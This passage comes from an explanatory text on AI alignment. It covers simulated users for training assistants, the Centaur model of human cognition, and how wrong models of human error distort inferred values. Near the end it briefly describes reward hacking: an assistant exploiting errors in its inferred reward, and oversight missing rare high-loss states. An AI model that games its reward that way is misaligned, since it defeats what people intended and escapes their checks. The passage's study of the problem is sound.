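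The third method is to fine-tune a model on real users' messages, which is behaviour cloning applied to text. Suh and colleagues used 268,636 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats between people and OpenAI's models. Another language model first summarised what each user wanted. The simulator then learned to use that summary and the conversation so far to predict the user's messages and when the user would leave. Since the summaries cover whole conversations, they may include wishes that users formed only after seeing the assistant's replies.

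The usual measure of such training is *perplexity*, the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to the next token a real user wrote. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model lowered its perplexity from 7.43 to 4.22, so the typical probability rose from 13 to 24 per cent. At that rate, a real user's 20-token message becomes about 80,000 times more probable. Perplexity measures only how well the simulator predicts wording, so a developer also needs to know whether the simulator helps to produce a better assistant.

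### One assistant, four simulated users

For an assistant, the user is part of the environment, because the user's next message determines the next state. Suh and colleagues therefore trained copies of one small assistant in the same way, changing only the language model that simulated the user. After each conversation of up to five exchanges, two other language models scored how helpful the assistant had been, and training reinforced behavior that raised the score. Each training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

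The researchers tested the results on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations with a checklist for judging each reply. They also paired every assistant with every simulator and scored the conversations from 0 to 100.

| Simulator used in training | WildBench: wins against starting assistant | WildBench: checklist items met | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
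| None (starting assistant) | – | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Role-playing | 55.4% | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-playing, real first message | 59.9% | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-playing, real first message and persona | 61.3% | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned, real first message | 68.4% | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The four trained assistants look almost equally good when tested with the role-playing user. Their differences appear only with the fine-tuned user, so a developer who tests an assistant with the simulator it was trained on could miss them. Personas added little once the conversation began with a real message. The assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them in 51.0 per cent of direct comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

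In the main test, 283 people each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. They talked to two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better reply each time. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6 per cent of its comparisons with the starting assistant, so the training made no measurable difference to real people. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1 per cent against the starting assistant and 57.3 per cent against the one trained with the role-playing user. The margins of error were about four percentage points.

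This is the most direct evidence that a better human model produces a better assistant. However, the role-playing simulator in this test also invented the user's first message, whereas the fine-tuned one started from a real message, so the human results don't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of using real messages. On WildBench, fine-tuning still helped when both simulators began with real messages, with a win rate of 60.0 per cent. The human test also covered only writing tasks. On WildBench, the advantage of fine-tuning over plain role-playing was largest in creative writing, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics and coding depends more on finding the right answer than on dealing with the user.

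Like a cloned Minecraft builder, the fine-tuned simulator may react unrealistically when the assistant does something that isn't in the recordings. Suh and colleagues propose starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns. This limits the simulator's errors, but it also prevents the assistant from learning strategies whose benefits appear later, such as asking a clarifying question early.

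### Why size helped only the fine-tuned simulator

Suh and colleagues also varied the size of the simulators. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the starting assistant on WildBench 67.9, 68.4 and 75.0 per cent of the time, respectively. For simulators that role-play personas, the win rate was 61.3 per cent with the original 14-billion-parameter model, and 60.0 and 63.3 per cent with newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, respectively. They do not consider this a significant gain.

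The proposed explanation is that the two kinds of simulator get better at different things as they grow. Fine-tuning trains a model to predict real users, and larger models do this better, with perplexity falling from 4.85 to 4.22 to 4.01 as size increased. A role-playing simulator is trained to be a good assistant, so a larger one writes more fluently, but this doesn't make it more like someone typing a hurried question.

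The explanation is plausible, but the figures fit it only loosely. Perplexity fell most between 7 and 14 billion parameters, but the assistant improved most between 14 and 32 billion. Of the two assistants trained with the newer role-playing models, the one trained with the larger model also beat the other 53.3 per cent of the time, with a margin of 2.7 points, so size may help role-playing a little.

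*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provides better support. It tested how well language models predicted about 26 million responses collected from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Models trained only to predict text did better than versions of the same models that developers had turned into assistants. The gap was small but grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

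Binz and colleagues also gave the models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality and education. This changed the accuracy of the predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations. Personas may still make a group of simulated users more varied, but these results give little reason to expect that describing a particular person will produce an accurate simulation of them.

### Comparing simulated users with real ones

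Running a study with people for every new simulator would be expensive, so researchers also compare simulated and real behaviour directly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the same customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators.

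Their index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four cover behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives at once, how they deal with uncertainty, and how they react to errors. The other two compare how often the agent succeeds and how customers rate it afterwards. If a behaviour occurs at rate $M$ among simulated customers and $H$ among people, its score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

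For example, 29 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7. The best simulator scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

These differences make the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators, which tend to give all the details at once, stay polite and rarely complain. Simulators also rate the agent more highly than people do. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human-like the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55 per cent of the scale, which is a reason not to use such ratings in place of people's judgements in RLHF. A prompt describing how real customers behave did not solve the problem. In a trial on 50 tasks, it brought some behaviours closer to people's but lowered one simulator's overall score from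 70.9 to 64.6.

Matching average rates is not enough if real users vary. If half of them are curt and half are chatty, a simulator that is always moderately talkative can have the right average length and resemble nobody. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, therefore compared whole distributions:

1. A language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation, such as how they make requests and respond to answers.
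2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm sorts real and simulated conversations into 500 groups of similar behaviour.
4. The researchers compare the share of real conversations in each group with the share of simulated ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if all the shares are equal.

In coding conversations, the best of 24 simulators had a divergence of 0.246 from real users, compared with 0.028 between two sets of real users. The gap was wider in writing conversations, where the best simulator's divergence was 0.411 and the divergence between real users was 0.020, even though that simulator was trained on WildChat, the source of the test conversations. Combining two simulators that behaved differently gave a closer match to real users than either did alone.

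The rankings from these two studies can disagree. HumanLM-opinion, a small model fine-tuned to imitate people, scored 0.247 in Mehri and colleagues' coding test, practically tied for first place. On τ-bench it scored only 46.9, far below most general-purpose models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such specialised models are poor at following the complex instructions that tell a τ-bench customer what to ask for. A simulator can therefore be realistic in open conversation but bad at playing a customer with a specific order to return. Neither ranking shows which simulator would train the best assistant, a question Suh and colleagues needed 283 people to answer.

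### Customers who decide not to buy

The people in the τ-bench study had a task to complete, so they had little reason to lose interest, as real customers often do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. A language model received the start of a real conversation and wrote the customer's next message. Another language model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

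In 374 conversations, the simulated messages were on average 0.40 too high for customers who never bought and 0.09 too high for those who did. Among the non-buyers, 25.1 per cent of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of simulated ones. When one real customer wrote "Busy", the simulator asked about the price. After a sales pitch, 45 per cent of real customers seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 75 per cent of simulated ones, so an agent trained with this simulator would learn that pitching works much better than it does.

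Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The average error fell from +0.24 to −0.04, but the difference between the two groups hardly changed. The error was now +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers. Chen concludes that the simulator now lost interest, but not in the right conversations.

However, even a perfect simulator would show a difference like this, because it isn't told who will buy. Suppose that at some point half the customers write "Busy" (0) and never buy, while the other half ask about the price (3) and always buy. A simulator given only the conversation should write each message half the time, for an average of 1.5. That is 1.5 too high for non-buyers and 1.5 too low for buyers, even though the simulator's messages match those of customers overall. The average error is therefore better evidence of a fault than the gap between groups, and a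 simple instruction nearly eliminated that error. Testing whether the gap also reflects a fault would require telling the simulator how interested each customer was, which is part of the goal that a human model takes as given.

### Centaur

Psychology experiments make it easier to test whether a language model predicts decisions, because participants choose from a few options. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, all written out as text. The table compares Centaur's cross-entropy (lower is better) with that of Llama and of models that psychologists had built for each task. Values in different rows aren't comparable.

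| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar type of task, but with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur assigned a typical probability of 64 per cent to the choices new participants made, compared with 57 per cent for the psychologists' models.

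Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was exploiting patterns in the sequence of choices. When they removed the instructions from four tasks, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four. When they removed everything except the choices, it beat them on two. It also kept predicting well when they replaced the instructions with an order to always choose J. This last result is weak evidence of a fault, because the recorded participants never received that order, and a model predicting their next choice should give more weight to their earlier choices. Centaur did significantly worse in every altered version, so it must have used some of the missing information.

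According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur's developers did not answer questions about these results before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told Live Science that the criticism shifts the burden of proof but doesn't refute the approach.

A broader test supports Centaur's developers. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on the same data. In 27 experiments, they kept the choices but masked what participants saw and the results of their choices. This removed 75.7 per cent of what the models had gained from training and made their predictions worse than chance, so the sequence of choices alone can't explain how well these models perform.

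The evidence on unfamiliar experiments is mixed. Only three of Oh and Gobet's 14 models predicted the results of such experiments better than the best model without fine-tuning. Binz and colleagues (2026) report that Centaur itself improved on new tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This result is the closest they come to answering the criticism that Centaur had merely learned patterns in its training data.

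### Predicting a choice and acting alone

A model that predicts people well can still behave unlike them when it acts on its own, as the cloned Minecraft builders did. Suppose someone chooses one slot machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then chooses a different machine 50 times. A rule that always predicts the previous choice is right 98 times out of 99, but a simulated player that follows it never switches machines.

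Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur by feeding its own choices back into it. In a task where the better of two options changes halfway, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, it made many more errors than people do.

The two research groups disagree about Centaur's behavior in a third task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, acting alone, explored in a similar way to people and earned about as much, 54.1 points against 52.8. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of remaining choices did not affect Centaur the way it affects people. Similar earnings don't show that Centaur explores like people, since different strategies can earn the same amount. A user simulator has to pass this kind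 of test, in which the model acts alone, because it builds on its own earlier messages.

Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) argues that predicting behaviour does not explain it, and that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics found Centaur could recall far more digits than a person can and respond with superhuman reaction times. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes similar tests. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition.

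A developer who only needs accurate predictions can do without a theory, but the simulated user still needs human limits, such as imperfect memory. A simulated user who remembers every detail of a long explanation will never need the assistant to repeat it, so the assistant won't learn when real people do. Centaur's tests don't show whether it could help to infer people's goals, because participants in most of its experiments were given a goal, such as earning points.

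## What a wrong human model does to the inferred values

All the replacements for the table predict people imperfectly, but even perfect predictions would not settle what a person wants. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes this point with a thought experiment in a post for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning. A computer with unlimited speed and memory has the complete table, which lists what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes the difficulties of observation and computation, but he considers it wide open.

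People make mistakes, so an assistant that is supposed to do better than the person must know which actions to copy and which to correct, but the table lists both in the same way. Better prediction doesn't help, because even a perfectly accurate model of behaviour only allows perfect imitation. Christiano therefore treats the model of people's mistakes as the main part of goal inference. A simple model of mistakes is good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

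### Four explanations for one table

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved that behaviour alone is not enough to separate values from mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

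Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Each pair that fits also has an opposite that fits. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as $p$ would treat its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose that a person in the two-by-two grid always takes a shortest path to the button, going right or left before up or down, and then presses. At least four pairs explain this:

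| Planner | Reward function | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best actions | 1 for pressing the button | Help to press the button |
| Chooses the worst actions | −1 for pressing the button | Keep the hand off the button |
| Does the same whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Chooses the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever this person does in each state | Copy the person |

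All four explanations predict the same action in all 16 states. Watching the person in other environments doesn't help, because the same constructions work there too. Asking the person doesn't help either, because an answer is also an action, and under the second explanation someone who says they want the button pressed has chosen the worst possible answer.

The ambiguity is therefore greater than in the feasible reward set, where the observer assumes that the person acts optimally. Mindermann and Armstrong also show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the greatest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward function. Without assumptions about the planner, the person's behaviour can't rule that reward function out.

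### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The last three explanations look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong tested whether this preference would select the sensible pair. They measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

The pair with the worst actions and the negated reward needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the sensible pair. The indifferent planner doesn't need to store the whole table, because a program can calculate the table from the sensible pair and treat it as what the person does regardless of reward. This takes a few extra lines, however many states there are. The same trick produces the fourth pair. All these odd explanations are therefore nearly as short as the shortest one that fits.

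For real people, the sensible pair may even be longer than the odd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account must specify how much of each price reflects this influence and how much reflects a liking for chocolate. The prices alone don't determine the split, so the account needs information not in the policy. Mindermann and Armstrong offer this last step only as a conjecture. Their argument also depends on the programming language, since a language could be designed to give the sensible pair a one-character name. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

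### Assumptions about how people err

People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few modest ones, combined with enough data, will be sufficient.

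For example, an observer could assume that in every state the person's most frequent action is the best one, and that only equally good actions are equally frequent. This rules out the second and third explanations in the table. The fourth remains possible, but it leads to the same actions in the grid as the first. However, the assumption also implies that the best policy is to do what the person does most often, so an assistant that relies on it can correct occasional slips but never a mistake the person makes most of the time. To correct such mistakes, the assistant needs a more specific assumption about which habits are mistakes.

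Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks, using a neural network as the planner. They still needed some normative assumption. They could assume that the person is close to Boltzmann-rational and start training from there, or learn the planner from tasks whose reward the observer already knows. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports that the method had a very limited advantage over assuming Boltzmann rationality. Shah's team attributed this to the network, which planned less reliably than an exact algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with a better planner. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah's team concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

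### A small error with a large effect

If the human model will always be somewhat wrong, it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred values. Hong and colleagues studied a learner that estimates the true reward parameters $\theta^*$ by choosing the parameters $\tilde\theta$ that make the person's recorded actions most probable. They measured the human model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's.

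Their first result is discouraging. For any environment with continuous actions, any human model and any set of recordings, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in $\theta$ is more than half the largest possible value, even though that person differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state and their most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones.

In a simple case, a person sets a dial to a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of $a^{\theta}(1-a)^{1-\theta}$. They want high numbers if $\theta$ is close to 1 and low ones if it is close to 0. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$. The real person fits this model except that, when $\theta$ is almost 0, they are about a billion times as likely as it predicts to set the dial in one tiny region next to 1. If the region is a trillionth wide, this happens only about once in 1,700 settings,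 and the divergence between the model and the person is about 0.01. If the only recording has the dial at 1, the learner infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. A learner who knew about the exception would infer that it is almost 0, with odds of hundreds of millions to one.

Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice. The quirk has to occur at exactly the recorded action, and the recording is not typical of the person's behaviour.

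### When the error stays in proportion

Their second result limits the error under two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s, \theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s, \theta^*)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ is the human model. The average on the right is over the states the person visits. The first condition is that exactly one $\theta$ best explains the recordings under the correct model. The second, *strong log-concavity*, is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as $\theta$ changes, with curvature at least $c$ in every state. Roughly, this means an action that becomes less likely as $\theta$ rises can't become more likely again as $\theta$ rises further.

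With unlimited recordings, the reasoning is short:

1. At the true $\theta^*$, the model's cross-entropy on the person's actions exceeds the lowest possible value by exactly the average divergence.
2. The learner's $\tilde\theta$ gives the lowest cross-entropy the model can reach, but no model can go below the lowest possible value. Moving from $\theta^*$ to $\tilde\theta$ therefore improves the cross-entropy by at most the divergence.
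3. Because of the curvature, a distance $d$ between $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ means a difference in cross-entropy of at least $cd^2/2$. So $cd^2/2$ is at most the divergence.

Suppose a person values one of two options 4.6 more than the other. With $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational person would choose the preferred option 99 per cent of the time. But this person picks at random once in every hundred choices, so they choose it 98.5 per cent of the time. A learner who doesn't know about the random picks infers a difference of 4.2, an error of 0.4. The divergence is 0.00105 and $c$ is 0.0099, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.46. The bound is large compared with the divergence because $c$ is small. When someone nearly always chooses the same option, their choices give little information about how strongly they prefer it.

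The second condition can fail even in a grid of nine squares. In an example from Hong and colleagues, the value of going up from the centre is $\theta$ or $10 - \theta$, whichever is larger. Going up is the best move if $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If a person goes up, $\theta$ could therefore be in either range, and a small error in the model could make the learner choose the wrong one.

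### Experiments with one unknown number

Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the human model relate to errors in the inferred reward. They used three small grids with lava, a distant goal of unknown value and a closer square worth 1. Moves went in the wrong direction 30 per cent of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about the future. They also used the game Lunar Lander, where the unknown was the position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged their engines, and others had not finished learning to fly. In all these cases, when the model differed only slightly from the person, the error in the inferred reward was also small.

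They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The researchers trained a cloned policy on the recordings to stand in for the true human. They then changed the learner's human model step by step from a near-optimal pilot to this clone, and the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

These results are encouraging, but each experiment inferred only one number, while people's values have many parts. The model of the real players also moved straight towards the correct one. In practice, a researcher may correct one bias and leave another that had been cancelling it out, which could make the inferred values less accurate for a while.

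### Which errors preserve the ranking

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly which errors the common planning rules tolerate under two standards. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

A learner that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no errors in that assumption, whether it has to find only the best policies or get the whole ranking of policies right. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the best policies if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But it gets the whole ranking right only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, possibly with a different $\beta$. Likewise, a learner that assumes the maximum entropy model gets the whole ranking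 right only if the person fits that model, possibly with a different amount of randomness.

The muffin, the cake and the bad soup show the difference between the two standards. Suppose the person takes the muffin 60 per cent of the time, the soup 30 per cent because it is nearest to the till, and the cake 10 per cent. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly ranks the muffin first but wrongly ranks the soup above the cake, so an assistant that uses this ranking serves soup when the muffins run out.

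Errors about how people value the future can do more damage. Suppose a person discounts by a factor of 0.99 per step, and somebody offers them 990 now for a repayment of 1,000 one step later. The repayment is worth 990 to them today, so they are indifferent and accept half the time. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.98 values the repayment at only 980 and expects the person to gain 10 from the loan. To explain their indifference, it infers that being in debt has a value of −10 to them. If everything else in the environment is worth less than 10, this imaginary dislike of debt dominates the inferred values. Even if the assumed discount factor is off by only 0.0001, a loan with a repayment of 100,000 has the same effect.

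Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that this problem is general. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in the opposite order. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions change the state, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is not guaranteed to be below 0.5 under any of the three standard planning rules.

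They also prove that no planning rule whose probabilities change smoothly with the rewards is safe against every small error in the observed policy. For example, if $\beta$ is 1, a person who values one option 0.001 more than another chooses it with probability 0.50025, and a person with the opposite preference chooses it with probability 0.49975. A bias of 0.0005 can therefore make the learner infer the opposite of what the person wants. This does almost no harm if the person is nearly indifferent, but it can do a lot of harm if their choices are nearly random for another reason, such as not understanding the options.

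Skalse and Abate criticise the more optimistic analysis by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan for three reasons. The analysis measures the distance between parameters, which can be tiny even when two reward functions rank everything in opposite ways. It assumes that only one reward function fits best, which is rarely true. It also does not establish whether strong log-concavity normally holds.

The two sets of results are mathematically compatible. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes, but their bound grows with the largest possible reward, so huge loans make it useless. Skalse and Abate's results cover the worst case over all reward functions. Excluding rewards as large as those loans could avoid some of the problems, but only if the person's true reward function isn't excluded too. In the recordings of pedestrians and drivers that Kim and colleagues analysed,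 changing the planning rule left the inferred rewards fairly similar, which suggests a milder effect for real people.

### Short-sightedness mistaken for a preference

Chan and colleagues measured what happens when a learner treats a biased person as Boltzmann-rational. In one example, a simulated person can walk to a nearby reward or a distant one. The person looks only a few steps ahead, so they don't consider the distant reward.

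Suppose, to simplify, that the nearby reward is worth 1 and the distant one is worth 1 or 4, with equal probability. The short-sighted person always goes to the nearby reward, so their behaviour gives no evidence about the distant one's value. A learner with a correct model of this person keeps both probabilities at 50 per cent. Another learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ and ignores the cost of walking. Under its model, a person chooses the nearby reward with probability 5 per cent if the distant one is worth 4, and 50 per cent if the two are equal. The probability it gives to the distant reward being worth 4 therefore falls to 9 per cent after one trip and below 1 per cent after two. If the distant reward is in fact worth 4, this learner would have done better to ignore the person, and more data will only increase the probability it gives to the wrong answer.

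In simulations with random environments and a driving task, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality could lead to worse inferences than using only the prior. Knowing the type of bias was often enough to avoid this, even without knowing its strength.

A bias can even help a learner that models it correctly. The driving task had four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved nearly the same under all of them, so a learner observing that driver did hardly better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much they valued speed. Observing this driver instead halved the learner's logarithmic error, from 1.38 to 0.69. All the people in these experiments were simulated, because measuring the errors required knowing the true reward functions.

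### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper bag with more peanuts on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

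Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the shopper wants good value or flashy packaging. Under each hypothesis, the preferred bag is worth 2 more than the other, and $\beta$ is 1. The robot then expects a shopper who wants good value to buy the flashy bag with probability 0.12, and one who wants flashy packaging to buy it with probability 0.88. When the shopper buys the flashy bag, the robot's probability that they want flashy packaging rises from 50 to 88 per cent. If the robot had known that the shopper saw only one bag, it would correctly have learned nothing from the purchase.

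Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grids where a person demonstrated a route past lava. They measured how much return the robot lost because its model of the person included the wrong set of options.

| Is the best option in the person's set? | How the robot's set differs from the person's | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some options missing, others added | −0.001 | 1.2 |
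| No | Only added options | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| No | Some options missing, others added | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median loss was zero in every row because most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The worst cases occurred when the person chose the best option they could see, but that option was the worst in the robot's set. For example, the shopper may have chosen the flashy bag to avoid a stale one that the robot doesn't know about. To the robot, the shopper seems to have deliberately taken the worse of two bags. Adding options to the robot's set makes it more likely to include the stale bag, so Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few.

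Freedman and colleagues also found that some mistakes do no harm on average. Suppose a person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, one of which is the person's real set and the other the set the robot assumes. If each set is equally likely to be the real one, the expected loss is zero, because swapping the sets turns every loss into an equal gain. But real oversights needn't balance out this way. When they simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, the robot lost 0.67.

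### A low average error and a rare disaster

Developers usually judge human models by their average error over recorded behaviour, which barely reflects errors in rare situations. Suppose a person smells gas on one evening in a thousand and then opens the windows with probability 0.99. A human model predicts every other evening perfectly but gives this action a probability of 0.01. The model's divergence from the person's behaviour is 4.5 on the evening with the leak, but only 0.0045 averaged over all evenings. Even much larger differences could not be detected from the Minecraft recordings.

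The bound from Hong and colleagues does not guarantee that such a small average error is harmless, because its second condition fails here. How much the person dislikes gas affects their behaviour only when there is a leak. On all other evenings, changing this part of $\theta$ changes nothing, so the curvature is zero. If the curvature is also averaged over all evenings, it is a thousand times smaller than on an evening with a leak. The rarity of leaks then reduces the divergence and the curvature by the same factor, which cancels out, so the bound on the error in this part of the person's values is as weak as if the cooker leaked every evening.

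Measuring the largest divergence in any state would reveal the fault, but the developer would have to check every state. Waiting for a leak to appear in ordinary recordings could take years.

Optimising the inferred reward makes rare errors more important. Suppose an assistant compares 1,000 plans whose true returns lie between 0 and 50. Its estimates are right for 999 of them and 100 too high for the other. The average error is only 0.1, but the assistant always chooses the plan it is wrong about. A person might never have tried that plan, so their recorded behaviour would not reveal the error.

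### Agreement across a large task space

An assistant could also ask questions instead of relying on recordings. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, analysed how many messages a person and an AI system need to exchange before they agree about a task. A function gives every state of the task a score between 0 and 1. The two have agreed when their expected scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability greater than $1 - \delta$. For one task with $D$ states, the number of messages that suffices is at most of the order of

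$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

The assumptions are generous in that both sides are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, send messages without noise, and know which states the other can tell apart at the start. The $D$ appears because the two sides may begin with different priors. If they had the same prior, the number of messages would not depend on the number of states.

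Ignoring constant factors, the bound at one message per second is 12 days for the environment with 20 on/off switches and about 35,000 years for 40. If the messages are noisy and both sides have limited computing power, Nayebi's upper bound becomes exponential in $D$.

However, these are upper bounds, so a faster method may exist. Nayebi proves a lower bound that grows with the number of tasks and the square of the number of participants, but not with $D$. Agreeing on exponentially many separate tasks therefore takes an exponential amount of communication, but a single task with a million states may not need a million messages.

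The definition of agreement also allows disagreement about rare disasters. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the person and the AI system may disagree completely about states with a combined probability of almost 1 per cent. Evenings with a gas leak have a probability of 0.1 per cent, so the two could have opposite views about leaks and still count as agreeing.

The encyclopedia article *Reward hacking* attributes a stronger conclusion to Nayebi's 2025 work. If the task space is large and the number of samples is finite, any form of oversight covers too few of the rare high-loss states. Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward function while defeating its purpose, is then inevitable somewhere. For random checks, the part about coverage follows from having far fewer checks than states. But a developer who suspects that gas leaks matter can ask the person about them without waiting for one to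 happen. For dangers nobody has thought of, the developer has to assume something about how the person's values in familiar states extend to unfamiliar ones.
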